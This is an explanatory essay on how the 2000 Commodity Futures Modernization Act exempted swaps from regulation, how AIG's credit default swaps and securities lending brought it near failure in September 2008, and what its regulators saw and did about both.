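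The Commodity Futures Modernization Act became law on 21 December 2000. The U.S. Code's *Jurisdiction of Commission; liability of principal for act of agent* (2000), which includes the Act's amendments, excluded swaps on interest rates, currencies, securities or credit risks from almost all of the CFTC's statute if both parties were large or regulated enough to qualify and did not trade on an organised trading facility. The main provisions that still applied concerned clearing. This exclusion removed even the power over fraud and manipulation that the CFTC had kept in 1993.

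The SEC had less authority over swaps to begin with, so it lost less. The Act excluded swaps from the definition of a security, and the statutory definition of a swap explicitly included credit default swaps. *Swap agreements*, a section of the U.S. Code, barred the SEC from registering swaps based on securities, or even suggesting that anyone register them. It also barred the SEC from requiring reports or records as a precaution against fraud, manipulation or insider trading. The SEC could still punish fraud afterwards, but it had no right to the routine information that might have shown how large the market was and who was selling.

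The Act also displaced state laws on gambling and bucket shops but left general laws against fraud in force (U.S. Code, 2003). A bucket shop took bets on stock prices without buying any stock, and New York had made running one a felony in 1909. Dinallo thought the wording of the 1909 law described a naked swap exactly.

Bank supervisors could still limit the swaps that banks sold, and the Act did not stop states from treating swaps as insurance.

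### New York's two answers

In the same year, somebody asked the New York Insurance Department whether a swap was insurance if the seller pays after a default and "such payment is not dependent upon the buyer having suffered a loss". The department replied that it was not. If it had said yes, sellers would have faced insurance rules on capital and on the risks they could take.

Dinallo, who took office in 2007, thought the question had been "very carefully crafted" to cover only naked swaps, and that market participants wrongly treated the answer as a ruling on all swaps. This criticism is a little unfair. An ordinary CDS pays on default whether or not the buyer owns the bonds, so the wording arguably fits the standard contract even when the buyer is hedging. The department could also have asked about swaps bought as hedges.

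On 22 September 2008, six days after the government rescued AIG, New York's insurance department partly reversed its position and announced that a credit default swap was insurance if the buyer had a material interest in the debt. According to Simpson Thacher's *New York State to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps as Insurance* (2008), only licensed financial guaranty insurers could have issued such swaps in New York from January 2009. Naked swaps, whose buyers have no such interest, would have stayed outside the rule, although a seller owes the same amount on either kind. In November the department's superintendent, Eric Dinallo, postponed the plan indefinitely in favour of federal regulation. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC and SEC authority over swaps and barred states from regulating them as insurance.

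### How the reasons for exemption held up

Congress could have given swaps legal certainty without removing the regulators. Born's opponents were right to want a law that provided it, because a market in which the loser can escape a contract by arguing that it was illegal is dangerous for everyone. The Working Group separately recommended a rule that nobody could escape a swap solely because it failed the conditions of an exemption, and the Act included such a rule. With that rule in place, a reporting or capital requirement need not have voided any contract.

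The argument that the parties were sophisticated is weaker. Sophisticated parties may not need protection from each other, but the people who suffer when a large seller fails are often not parties to its contracts. Buyers also need information to discipline sellers. Dinallo pointed out that a buyer did not know how much risk its seller was taking on, and after 2000 no agency could use the CFTC's or SEC's ordinary powers to find out for the whole market.

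The Working Group's better argument was that most dealers already had a supervisor. In 1998 the world's 25 largest derivatives dealers were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. A few American dealers belonged to insurance, finance or energy companies, but the Working Group considered them too small to need legislation and recommended only continued monitoring. AIG, whose swap portfolio later became the largest single problem in the market, was an insurance group. Long-Term Capital Management had also exposed a gap in information about the unregulated affiliates of broker-dealers. The Working Group asked Congress for access to more of this information, but Greenspan declined to endorse that request.

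Nobody can test the argument that regulation would have driven the business to London, because the United States never imposed the rules. The worry was reasonable if only one country adopted such rules, but it is incomplete as an argument about safety, because keeping the business in New York helps only if American regulators can supervise it. The Act stopped the market regulators from doing so.

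### Sixty trillion dollars of what?

When Congress debated the Act, credit default swaps were a small part of the market. Interest rate and currency contracts made up 98 percent of the $80 trillion in contracts the Working Group was considering. Lawrence Summers, Treasury secretary in 2000, later testified that credit default swaps grew a hundredfold between 2000 and 2008, according to inquiry commission text reproduced by Kalyana (2011). By 2007 their notional value had passed $60 trillion. Dinallo put the highest estimate at $62 trillion, compared with a total of about $16 trillion of corporate, mortgage-backed and asset-backed debt.

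The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate payments, $10 million in the pension fund's case. It overstates what they can lose for two reasons. First, the seller pays the notional amount minus what the bonds are still worth, which is $6 million in the example. Second, dealers usually hedge. If the bank buys the same protection from a second dealer, the two contracts have a combined notional value of $20 million, but the bank has passed on its risk and only the second dealer stands to lose the $6 million. Because these hedges add to the notional total, the gap between $62 trillion and $16 trillion does not measure how many swaps were naked.

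A contract's market value, the cost of replacing it today, is usually far smaller. The CFTC's release cited a GAO estimate of about 3 percent of notional value for interest rate and currency contracts. That estimate is a poor guide to credit default swaps, because a single default can cost the seller of a $10 million CDS most of the notional amount at once. If interest rates move by one percentage point, a party to a $10 million interest rate swap owes only an extra $100,000 a year. Hedges also work only while the other side can pay. If the second dealer fails, the bank still owes the pension fund $6 million and has nothing coming in to cover it. So $60 trillion was a bad measure of likely losses, but the net figure understates the risk if a big seller is in trouble.

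### Did the exemption contribute to the crisis?

Congress set up the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, but its members could not agree. The R Street Institute (2018) describes three separate reports. In its account, the six Democratic appointees, including Born, mainly blamed too little government intervention, three Republican appointees found many interacting causes, and Peter Wallison wrote his own report.

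The majority argued that unregulated derivatives helped produce the bad mortgages as well as spread the losses. Investors who could buy protection were more willing to hold securities built from risky loans, so lenders could sell more of those loans. Credit default swaps also made synthetic collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) possible, according to a 2011 U.S. House of Representatives hearing that discussed the majority's findings. An ordinary mortgage CDO owns mortgage securities, while a synthetic one sells protection on them. If a $10 million mortgage security becomes worthless, its owner loses $10 million. If five synthetic CDOs have each sold $10 million of protection on it, their investors lose another $50 million to the buyers of that protection.

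Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, replied that the commission had searched diligently and found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the crisis through connections between firms. AIG was the only company known to have failed because of them, and blaming swaps for that was like blaming lending whenever a bank fails. He thought Lehman was a better test. It was a major derivatives dealer, it went bankrupt, and the commission found no sign that its unpaid swaps caused significant losses at any other firm, including firms that had sold protection on Lehman itself. (He attributed the crisis to government housing policy.)

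Wallison and the majority counted different things as evidence. Wallison looked for a cause without which there would have been no crisis, and for recorded losses that passed from one firm to another through swaps. The majority accepted contributing causes, and included the effect of swaps on how many risky securities investors bought. Lehman's failure is evidence against the simplest account, in which one dealer's default brings down the rest. AIG is much weaker evidence for Wallison, because the government rescued it before its trading partners had to bear its default. Their lack of losses may only show that the rescue worked. Dinallo, who took part in the rescue, thought the risk of letting AIG go bankrupt was too great, but his judgement concerns a bankruptcy that did not happen.

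The majority's argument also has a gap, because swaps could have multiplied mortgage losses even in a regulated market. Wallison complained that the majority often used witnesses' opinions in place of data, but even clear proof that swaps did harm would count against the Act only if some agency would have regulated them without it. That is doubtful for the first few years, since the 1993 exemption had already left the market mostly unregulated and the CFTC's new leadership supported the exclusion. The Act mattered more as the market grew. The Working Group had promised to keep watching and to reconsider regulation if problems appeared, but after 2000 the CFTC and SEC would have needed a new statute to act on what they saw, and Congress did not pass one until 2010.

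## How swaps and securities lending brought AIG down

AIG was a large seller in the swap market that Congress had exempted in 2000. At its peak it had more than $1 trillion of assets and 76 million customers, and most of its revenue came from ordinary insurance. A small subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold its credit default swaps. Peirce (2014), in *Securities Lending and the Untold Story in the Collapse of AIG*, argues that securities lending contributed as much as the swaps to AIG's near-failure in September 2008, which is usually blamed almost entirely on that subsidiary. AIG's life insurance companies had been lending out their bonds for cash, and AIG had put much of the cash into mortgage securities. Both businesses lost tens of billions of dollars, and AIG ran out of money when both needed cash in the same week.

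### The $78 billion that mattered

At the end of 2007, AIG's credit default swaps had a notional value of $527 billion. McDonald and Paulson (2015) use AIG's accounts to break down this total in *AIG in Hindsight*.

| Debt that AIG insured | Notional value |
|---|---|
| Corporate loans | $230 billion |
| Prime residential mortgages | $149 billion |
| Corporate debt and securities built from corporate loans | $70 billion |
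| Multi-sector CDOs | $78 billion |

AIG's losses on credit default swaps came mainly from insuring multi-sector CDOs, which were pools of securities backed by several kinds of loan. By September 2008, about three-quarters of the multi-sector CDOs AIG insured, by value, had some exposure to subprime mortgages. They accounted for 98 percent of the $11.5 billion that AIG lost on the swaps in 2007. That loss was twice what AIG Financial Products had earned from 1994 to 2006. AIG lost another $28.6 billion on the swaps in 2008. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to review the government's bailouts, reported in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) that the losses came from just 125 of the subsidiary's roughly 44,000 contracts.

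AIG thought these swaps were almost risk-free because it insured only the "super senior" layer of each CDO. This layer ranks above even the AAA layer, so it is the last to bear losses. If it starts at 20 percent, a $1 billion CDO must lose $200 million before this layer loses anything. AIG Financial Products set the starting point so that its model showed no losses with 99.85 percent confidence, even in a scenario based on the worst recession since the Second World War. Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on the swaps.

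For more than a year he was right in the narrow sense that AIG had lost nothing from missed payments on the CDOs it insured. The first such loss, of $15 million, came in the last quarter of 2008. But by the end of September 2008, AIG had already handed over about $32 billion in collateral on these swaps.

Selling a swap is economically the same as borrowing money to buy the insured debt, as McDonald and Paulson point out. Counting the swaps this way raises AIG's assets at the end of 2007 from the reported 11 times its equity of $96 billion to about 16 times. Its exposure to real estate was nearly four times its equity, close to the figures for Citigroup and Bank of America. This comparison makes AIG's position look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes the $149 billion of swaps on prime mortgages, which lost very little. But AIG had bet in only one direction, whereas dealers usually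 hedge.

### How a swap drained cash without a default

AIG's model estimated losses from defaults but left out collateral. Most of the contracts required AIG to post collateral once the insured debt had fallen in value by more than a set amount, called the threshold. Goldman Sachs had $17.1 billion of swaps with a threshold of 4 percent, as long as AIG Financial Products kept a rating in the AA category. The French bank Société Générale had $18.6 billion with a threshold of 8 percent, on similar conditions. Some contracts had no threshold, so AIG had to post collateral for any fall in value, and others did not provide for collateral.

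Suppose a bank has a $1 billion swap from AIG with a 4 percent threshold, and the insured debt falls 15 percent in value but is still paying in full.

| | Fall in value | Threshold | Collateral call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a downgrade of AIG | $150 million | $40 million | $110 million |
| After a downgrade removes the threshold | $150 million | None | $150 million |

Before the downgrade, the bank was in effect lending AIG the $40 million that AIG could keep under the threshold. The downgrade ends that loan, at a time when other lenders are also likely to be nervous about AIG.

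AIG could get such generous terms because the parent company guaranteed AIG Financial Products' debts and had a AAA rating until March 2005. Few banks could compete with that. The guarantee also made the parent liable for the subsidiary's debts, so AIG could not let the subsidiary fail on its own. According to Peirce, executives at the parent had not known that the collateral calls depended on the market value of the insured debt, and had not prepared to meet them.

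The collateral calls began in the summer of 2007. The CDOs hardly traded, so there was no market price to show how much value they had lost, and AIG spent months arguing with its counterparties about valuations. AIG maintained that prices were low only because buyers had temporarily disappeared. This became harder to defend when the rating agencies downgraded some of the CDOs and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch announced large losses on similar holdings. AIG's own losses also threatened its credit rating, and each downgrade allowed counterparties to demand more collateral. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies cut AIG's rating to the A range.

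| Date in 2008 | Total collateral called on multi-sector swaps | Collateral AIG had posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

The collateral calls rose by $8.6 billion between Friday 12 September and Monday 15 September. McDonald and Paulson attribute the increase to the downgrade clauses. Société Générale accounted for more than $5.5 billion of it, but losing an 8 percent threshold on $18.6 billion of swaps would explain only about $1.5 billion. Other rating clauses or lower valuations of the CDOs presumably made up the rest.

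### Swaps that saved European banks capital

Swaps on corporate loans and prime mortgages were the two largest groups in AIG's portfolio, making up $379 billion of the $527 billion total. AIG sold them mainly to European banks that wanted to hold less capital.

The Panel explains this with a hypothetical bank that has a $1 billion pool of loans. Under the Basel rules then in force, the bank might need $80 million of capital, or 8 percent. It splits the pool so that an $80 million junior layer takes the first losses, and buys protection from AIG on the other $920 million. If the bank's claim on AIG has a lower risk weight than the loans, the bank needs less capital. The Panel does not calculate the saving. For example, if the risk weight fell from 100 percent to 20 percent, the capital required against the $920 million would fall from $73.6 million to $14.7 million. The bank could pay AIG's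 fee out of the saving and use the rest to make more loans. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called this a "balance sheet rental".

The lower risk weight was available because the seller was itself a bank. Habayeb's internal memo *Regulatory Capital Transactions* (2008) describes how AIG Financial Products sold these swaps through Banque AIG, its regulated French banking subsidiary. The Basel rules treated claims on banks as safer than ordinary loans, but Banque AIG passed the risk on to AIG Financial Products through matching contracts. As with the conduits, the capital rules gave banks credit for a guarantee largely regardless of who would ultimately have to pay.

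These swaps did little harm to AIG. It recorded a loss of $379 million on them in 2008, or 0.1 percent of their notional value, and had posted less than $500 million in collateral on them as of 16 September. AIG expected the banks to cancel the swaps after moving to the newer Basel II rules, and its filing for early 2009 shows that $192.6 billion remained at the end of March.

If AIG had gone bankrupt, the banks that had bought its swaps would have lost their protection and needed more capital in the middle of a panic, which worried officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. McDonald and Paulson doubt that this would have mattered much, because European regulators could have given the banks time to adjust. That is plausible for the capital rules, but it is harder to know whether the banks' lenders would have been as patient.

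### A month's cash in long-term mortgages

A securities lender lends securities such as bonds and takes cash as collateral. The borrower may want a bond to sell it short, betting that its price will fall, or to deliver it to a customer. The lender invests the cash, pays the borrower part of the return and keeps the rest. It has to give back the cash when the borrower returns the bond, so lenders usually choose safe investments that they can sell quickly.

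AIG ran this business through an affiliate, which collected bonds from the group's life insurers and lent them to banks and broker-dealers, nearly always for a month. At the end of 2007, 65 percent of the cash collateral was invested in securities that were sensitive, directly or indirectly, to house prices and mortgage defaults. Another 19 percent was in corporate bonds, and the remaining 16 percent was in cash and short-term investments. In an industry survey that McDonald and Paulson cite, the average lender had 33 percent in mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities and CDOs, and 25 percent in cash and short-term investments.

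Suppose one of the life insurers lends a bank a $100 million bond and receives $102 million in cash. If AIG invests the cash in the same proportions, about $66 million goes into housing-related securities and only $16 million stays in cash or something close to it. A month later the bank returns the bond and wants its $102 million back. Normally AIG would lend the bond to somebody else and use the new borrower's cash to repay the bank. If nobody wants to deal with AIG, it has to sell investments, and if the housing-related securities now sell for half of what it paid, it is $33 million short. The insurer may then have to sell the returned bond too to cover the shortfall.

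AIG's securities lending programme grew from less than $30 billion at the end of 2003 to a peak of $88.4 billion in the third quarter of 2007. In 2007, AIG had 19 percent of its American life insurers' assets out on loan. MetLife, another insurer with a large lending business, never had more than 10 percent.

In December 2005, AIG Financial Products decided to stop insuring new subprime CDOs because, according to its lawyers, it thought mortgage lending standards had deteriorated. At about the same time, AIG's securities lending business began buying large amounts of mortgage securities. One part of AIG was increasing a risk that another part had just judged too dangerous. The Panel regards this as a failure of company-wide risk management.

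The swap subsidiary did not fully act on its own judgement either. It completed deals already under way, kept its existing swaps and bought almost no protection against them. The managers of some insured CDOs could also replace old mortgage securities with new ones. As a result, about 26 percent of the multi-sector portfolio came to include securities from 2006 and 2007, the worst years for American mortgages, though AIG had largely stopped selling the swaps by then.

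### What the life insurers lost

AIG's securities lending was already shrinking in 2008, but borrowers' worries about the swaps made it much harder to wind down. Some borrowers shortened their loans from one or three months to a few days or overnight. To keep borrowers, AIG accepted less cash than the bonds were worth, in some cases only 90 percent of their value, and the parent made up the difference for the insurers. By the end of August, the parent had put $3.3 billion into the programme to cover these gaps and losses on investments. By then AIG was losing money on the lending itself and continued it partly to avoid a run.

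Securities borrowers ran on AIG anyway, asking for about $24 billion of their cash back between 12 and 30 September. AIG paid them $5.2 billion on 15 September alone.

AIG's life insurers lost about $21 billion on securities lending in 2008. McDonald and Paulson took the eleven with more than $5 billion of assets each and subtracted the capital they received because of the rescue from their year-end capital. By that measure, eight would have had negative capital. The largest shortfall was at AIG Annuity, a Texas company that had lent out nearly 40 percent of its assets and lost $7.1 billion. It ended the year with $3.2 billion of capital, but without the rescue it would have had about minus $2.8 billion.

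Dinallo, the New York superintendent, told Congress instead that the life insurers would have been solvent by about $10 billion without federal help (quoted in McDonald and Paulson 2014, an earlier version of *AIG in Hindsight*). The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because on McDonald and Paulson's own figures AIG's life insurers together would still have had about $3.4 billion in capital. But each insurer was a separate company with its own policyholders, and a surplus at a Delaware insurer would not automatically have paid claims at a Texas one. McDonald and Paulson's calculation also uses year-end figures, so it includes losses from the months after the rescue. It is good evidence that securities lending threatened particular insurers, but weaker evidence of their exact condition in mid-September.

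### The weekend before the rescue

AIG's parent company started the third quarter with $17.6 billion of cash, according to AIG's filing. It had about $8 billion left when AIG executives met Fed officials on the evening of Friday 12 September. They expected to need $18.6 billion over the following week if the rating agencies downgraded the company. AIG was also having trouble selling the commercial paper that funded some of its other businesses. It still had more than $1 trillion of assets, but most of those it could sell quickly belonged to its insurance companies. The FCIC's chapter *September 2008* explains that insurance regulators limited how much cash those companies could send to the parent.

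Robert Willumstad, then AIG's chief executive, recalled that the company's estimate of how much money it needed rose from $20 billion on Friday to $40 billion on Saturday evening and $60 billion by Sunday night. On Monday, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase tried to organise a $75 billion loan from private banks, but they had given up by Tuesday morning.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then took the banks' draft terms and added a $10 billion cushion. On 16 September it offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion at 8.5 percentage points above a standard interbank rate, in return for a 79.9 percent stake that would go to the Treasury. AIG's board accepted that evening, and the company borrowed $14 billion the same night. Further loans, Treasury investments and purchases of AIG's troubled assets brought the total assistance available to $182.3 billion. The amount outstanding was $133.3 billion,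 according to the Panel's June 2010 report.

At least $58 billion of the assistance addressed problems related to securities lending. About $19 billion of this was new capital for the life insurers, and most of the rest repaid securities borrowers. Buyers of the swaps received $17.7 billion of collateral after the rescue. A vehicle set up by the New York Fed then paid them $26.8 billion for the insured CDOs so that they would cancel the swaps. McDonald and Paulson do not count the $26.8 billion as a subsidy, because it was the estimated market value of the CDOs, and the vehicle later sold them at a modest gain.

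If AIG had defaulted, the swaps' buyers could have kept the collateral they already had, so their immediate loss would have been roughly the $11.4 billion shortfall. Six banks were owed $10 billion of it. Société Générale had the most to lose relative to its size, with 7.6 percent of its equity at stake. This gives some support to Wallison's view that swaps did not spread ruinous losses from firm to firm.

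But the banks might have responded to the loss by selling assets. If all six had done so to restore their previous ratio of equity to assets, they would have had to sell about $312 billion when buyers were already scarce. The banks would also have been left with the risk on the CDOs that AIG had insured. In September 2008, nobody outside AIG and the government could see how the exposure was divided, so lenders had reason to suspect every bank that might have dealt with AIG.

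### Short of cash, or bankrupt?

A firm is illiquid if it cannot turn its assets into cash quickly at a fair price, and insolvent if its assets are worth less than its debts. The difference matters for judging AIG's rescue because a loan can save an illiquid firm and the lender should get its money back, while lending to an insolvent firm shifts its losses to someone else.

Officials at the New York Fed told the Panel that they had believed AIG was solvent, based on its balance sheet. They said the private banks withdrew because AIG's needs were growing quickly and Lehman's failure had made the banks want to keep their own capital. But the inspector general for the bailout programme, whom the Panel also cites, reported that an analysis of AIG's finances had found that the company needed more cash than its assets were worth. The FCIC found that the Fed's policymakers heard at the time that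 AIG had a liquidity crisis, and that it was unclear whether it was also insolvent. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, later testified that he had thought it might lose "billions or tens of billions of dollars" on the loan, according to Insurance Journal's *Unfamiliar Fed Saw 'Exceptional' Risks in AIG Situation, Says Geithner* (2014).

McDonald and Paulson note that AIG lost $99 billion in 2008, more than the $96 billion of equity it had at the start of the year. This suggests that AIG may have been insolvent on 16 September but doesn't prove it, because AIG had raised $20 billion of new capital in May and the annual loss includes three and a half months after the rescue.

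McDonald and Paulson have better evidence on the mortgage assets. Cassano and the head of securities lending had described these as "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full whatever their current price. If that was right, AIG's problem was only a shortage of cash. McDonald and Paulson tracked the securities bought by the New York Fed's vehicles, following them until October 2014, and compared investors' losses of principal.

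| | Securities from the lending business | CDOs that AIG had insured |
|---|---|---|
| Price the Fed's vehicle paid in late 2008, as a share of face value | 53 percent | 47 percent |
| Share of securities with write-downs by October 2014 | 36 percent | 59 percent |
| Write-downs by October 2014, as a share of original face value | 5.1 percent | 12 percent |

So the securities would not be repaid in full. The recorded write-downs were much smaller than the discounts of about half in late 2008, which suggests that part of the fall in price came from the panic. But the write-downs were not final, since about a third of the principal was still outstanding, and buyers in 2011 and 2012, well after the worst of the panic, still paid only about half of the remaining face value. AIG therefore had real losses as well as a shortage of cash, and nobody can say exactly how much of the 2008 discount came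 from expected losses and how much from panic.

The two problems also made each other worse. Selling enough assets at September 2008 prices to meet the calls might have made AIG insolvent, and the government loan spared it from having to sell them. AIG repaid the assistance in 2012, and the government made a $22.7 billion profit, according to Carrier Management (2014). That profit is weak evidence that AIG was solvent when the Fed stepped in, because AIG had four years of public support in which to sell businesses and wait for markets to recover.

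## What each of AIG's supervisors could see and do

AIG had many supervisors while it built up the swaps and mortgage securities that later drained its cash. Timothy Geithner, by then Treasury secretary, listed them in January 2010 in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012): regulators in 20 states, more than 130 foreign governments and the OTS. But he said "no one was adequately aware of what was really going on at AIG". This was largely true of the swaps but less true of securities lending, because state regulators had found the mortgage securities more than a year before the rescue.

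| Supervisor | Part of AIG | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| OTS | The savings bank and, through the parent company, the whole group | Keep the savings bank sound |
| Insurance departments of 14 states and Puerto Rico | 71 American insurers | Make sure each insurer could pay claims |
| SEC | The affiliate that ran securities lending, a registered broker-dealer from 2006 | Protect customers and keep markets honest |
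| Commission Bancaire, the French bank regulator | Banque AIG, and coordination of supervision in Europe | Supervise the French bank |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | None before the rescue | None towards AIG, though the Fed could make emergency loans |

### A small savings bank with a very large parent

The OTS chartered AIG Federal Savings Bank in 1999, and the bank opened in 2000. Because AIG now owned a thrift, the OTS became the consolidated supervisor of the whole group. At the end of 2008, the savings bank had $1.27 billion in assets, or 0.14 percent of AIG's total.

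Congress had written the law on thrift holding companies to protect the thrift from a parent that might take money out of it. *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group* (Finn, 2010) traces the aim of protecting the thrift through every version of the law since 1959. Finn ran the OTS's northeast region and was defending the agency before the Congressional Oversight Panel. He quoted a thrift regulator who told the Senate in 1967 that the public has no stake in how most parent companies use their subsidiaries, but does have one when a subsidiary holds insured savings.

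The OTS could examine AIG's parent company and its subsidiaries. It could restrict an activity anywhere in the group if it had reasonable cause to believe the activity seriously threatened the thrift. If a subsidiary had its own functional regulator, the OTS had to consult that regulator before examining further. It could ask the subsidiary directly for information only on certain grounds, such as a material risk to the thrift or the parent. OTS staff told the Congressional Oversight Panel that, as far as they knew, the agency had never invoked this power at AIG.

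The OTS could reasonably rely on other regulators for most of AIG, since by Finn's figures about 85 percent of the group's capital was in companies that another agency supervised or licensed. But AIG Financial Products, apart from its French bank, was in the remaining 15 percent. No functional regulator supervised it, so the OTS had no other agency to rely on, or to consult before examining it.

### The OTS at the swap unit

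The OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses, including the swap unit, in 2004. In March 2006 it sent AIG's board the findings of its 2005 examination, which criticised the unit's stress tests, accounting policies and documentation of complex deals, among other things. These were sensible criticisms of how the unit managed risk, but they did not lead the OTS to limit the swaps.

It is unclear how much the examiners knew about the swaps at this stage. Joseph Gonzales, who had been the examiner in charge, told the FCIC that for a time the OTS did not know about them, although AIG's annual reports described the portfolio and gave its size. But Scott Polakoff, the agency's acting director, testified at a U.S. House of Representatives (2009) hearing that the OTS had known since 2004 or earlier that AIG was selling credit default swaps.

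By 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision's examiners knew how large the unit's super senior swaps had become. They reviewed the unit between 23 April and 13 July of that year, while subprime mortgages were already failing. Their *Targeted Review* (2007) records that the swaps had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in the year to March 2007. It rates the swaps' risk as low, on the grounds that the portfolio was diversified and the firm had little appetite for risk.

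The evidence for that rating came mostly from AIG Financial Products. The examiners noted that the unit's main risk system did not capture "the potentially significant risks in this product". The system calculated the risk as zero because past data implied that the chance of a loss was so small. But the examiners were still satisfied with the unit's extra procedures, which included the worst-case model that set the starting point of each super senior layer. They also recorded the unit's own estimate that it had $25.2 billion of exposure through CDOs that contained subprime mortgages. Polakoff later told Congress that $50 billion of the swaps were linked to subprime borrowers, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

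The model assessed the risk of defaults, and the examiners did not ask separately about cash needs. Their review left out AIG Financial Products' treasury operations and capital, and its unredacted passages on the swaps do not mention collateral calls. Within weeks, Goldman Sachs sent AIG its first collateral call.

The examiners saw that the fall in the subprime market might make past data a poor guide. They planned an in-depth review of subprime exposure, including the swaps, but put it off until 2008. According to the FCIC, the agency said it was short of time and staff.

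Finn gave a more favourable account of 2007. He told the Panel that after a targeted review early that year, the OTS had recommended that AIG revisit its modelling assumptions because the subprime market was getting worse. That would have been good advice, but the review's summary calls the unit's risk management adequate and recommends only better measurement of possible future exposures and better reporting of exceptions to credit limits. The OTS may have given the advice elsewhere, such as in its examination of the parent company, which began that June. Even so, recommending that a company revisit its model is a mild response if the supervisor thinks the model may be missing a large risk.

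The OTS was much firmer with the savings bank, where it could find a problem and make AIG pay to fix it. In June 2007, while the swap review was under way, it took formal action over home loans that an affiliate had made on the bank's behalf. It required help for borrowers who might lose their homes and made AIG set aside $128 million for affordable loans and refunds of excessive fees.

In February 2008 AIG's auditors found a material weakness in how AIG valued the swaps, and the OTS then put more pressure on the parent company. In a letter of 10 March, quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), the OTS wrote that AIG's oversight of the unit "lacks critical elements of independence, transparency, and granularity". It also downgraded the group's supervisory rating that month. AIG responded with a plan to improve its controls,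 which the OTS was reviewing in August. Better controls might have made AIG's valuations more accurate, but by then the company needed cash.

The OTS did not start the promised in-depth review of the swaps until September 2008, ten days before AIG asked the Fed for help, and finished it in October, after the rescue. On 16 September, the OTS restricted the savings bank's dealings with the rest of AIG and required it to keep a minimum amount of liquid assets. These measures protected the bank's depositors, as the law intended.

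### Europe accepts the OTS as equivalent

AIG Financial Products did much of its business from London. The European Union's Financial Conglomerates Directive, adopted in December 2002, required a foreign financial group operating in Europe to have a group supervisor in its home country equivalent to a European one. Without one, European regulators might supervise parts of a group while nobody supervised the whole.

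The OTS wanted European regulators to accept it as AIG's equivalent supervisor. It set up a unit for large international groups, which Finn helped to run in 2004. The FCIC quotes the OTS as telling European officials that it would carry out "continuous on-site reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries". The Commission Bancaire accepted the OTS as equivalent in January 2007. British and other European regulators then left supervision of the London unit to the OTS, except where the unit's activities affected Banque AIG.

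This decision gave the OTS no new legal powers. American law still limited what it could do to AIG and required it to put the savings bank first. European regulators were therefore relying on an agency whose staff later told the Congressional Oversight Panel that the swap business had been outside its regulatory authority. John Reich, who ran the OTS until early 2009, told the FCIC that he had not understood what responsibilities the directive gave his agency.

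Polakoff pointed out to the House that the French regulator still supervised about $306 billion of the $430 billion in swaps. These were mainly the capital-saving swaps, which lost very little, so they did not carry most of the risk. Banque AIG also passed its risk on to AIG Financial Products, so an examiner in Paris could have found the French bank well hedged without learning whether AIG Financial Products could pay.

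The directive did have one useful effect. To meet its European commitments, the OTS held annual meetings, known as supervisory colleges, for AIG's main supervisors. At one, the Texas insurance department told the OTS about a serious problem in another part of AIG.

### What the insurance departments did about securities lending

Each of AIG's American insurers answered mainly to the state where it was based. The states named a lead regulator for each type of insurance, and Texas led on life insurance. A lead regulator coordinated examinations but had no extra legal authority over insurers based in other states. State regulators looked at the parent company only so far as it affected their insurers. Joel Ario, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, told the same U.S. House hearing that AIG generally answered the states' questions about the parent, but that the states had no clear authority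 to examine the parent if AIG refused.

New York's insurance department was the first to learn that AIG was investing cash from securities lending in mortgage securities. It saw the purchases in mid-2006, in AIG's reports on its insurers' capital. The department did not object because the securities were then liquid and rated AAA, although that rating does not guarantee a good price in a hurried sale.

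The Texas insurance department found the purchases during an examination in mid-2007 and treated them as a problem. It and other state departments required monthly reports and worked with AIG on a plan. The plan used guarantees in the short term and a longer-term wind-down, gradual enough that the insurers would not have to sell the securities at a loss.

In November 2007 the Texas regulators reported at the supervisory college that the lending programme had about $1 billion of unrealised losses, and then discussed the programme privately with the OTS. The OTS did not follow up. Yet the programme needed a supervisor for the whole group, because the parent had to cover its shortfalls while also meeting collateral calls on the swaps. The OTS, unlike Texas, could examine the swap unit.

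By September 2008 the departments had helped to reduce the lending portfolio from $76 billion, which was below the programme's overall peak, to $58 billion. This was progress, but losses were growing much faster than the portfolio was shrinking. By July 2008 the insurers had $5 billion of realised losses and another $7.9 billion of unrealised ones. In hindsight, selling faster in late 2007, when the loss was $1 billion, would probably have been cheaper. A quick sale would still have cost more than $1 billion, because selling tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities at once would have pushed prices down further.

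The state regulators maintained that the insurers could have wound down the securities lending programme without significant help from the parent if the swaps had not caused a panic. Ario called securities lending a "manageable" problem that the swap unit's troubles had turned into a run, and he described state regulation as the success story of AIG. The Congressional Oversight Panel, however, thought the programme's cash shortfall, which it put at more than $15 billion, might have threatened some insurers' solvency without government help.

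The regulators are probably right about the timing of the run. Borrowers had renewed their loans for months and left in large numbers only when the parent was close to failure. But the swaps did not cause the insurers' losses on mortgage securities, and those losses had reached nearly $13 billion before the run began. It is also hard to call the outcome a success, because McDonald and Paulson found that most of the large life insurers depended on the rescue for their capital. The departments did better than the OTS because they found the problem and reduced it, but they had let it grow for more than a year and then chose a slow remedy.

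State rules kept a large amount of money away from the parent's creditors, but regulators could relax those rules. On 15 September 2008 New York's governor announced that the state would let AIG draw $20 billion from its insurance subsidiaries. The plan might have saved the parent, but the subsidiaries would have taken on some of its risk. The federal rescue made the plan unnecessary.

It is still unclear how much AIG concealed from its supervisors. PropertyCasualty360's *Five years later AIG bailout still resonates* (2013) reports that New York's financial regulator reopened an inquiry that year into whether the company had misled them. If it did, AIG would be partly to blame for what they missed, but that would not explain why the OTS failed to follow up on what Texas had told it.

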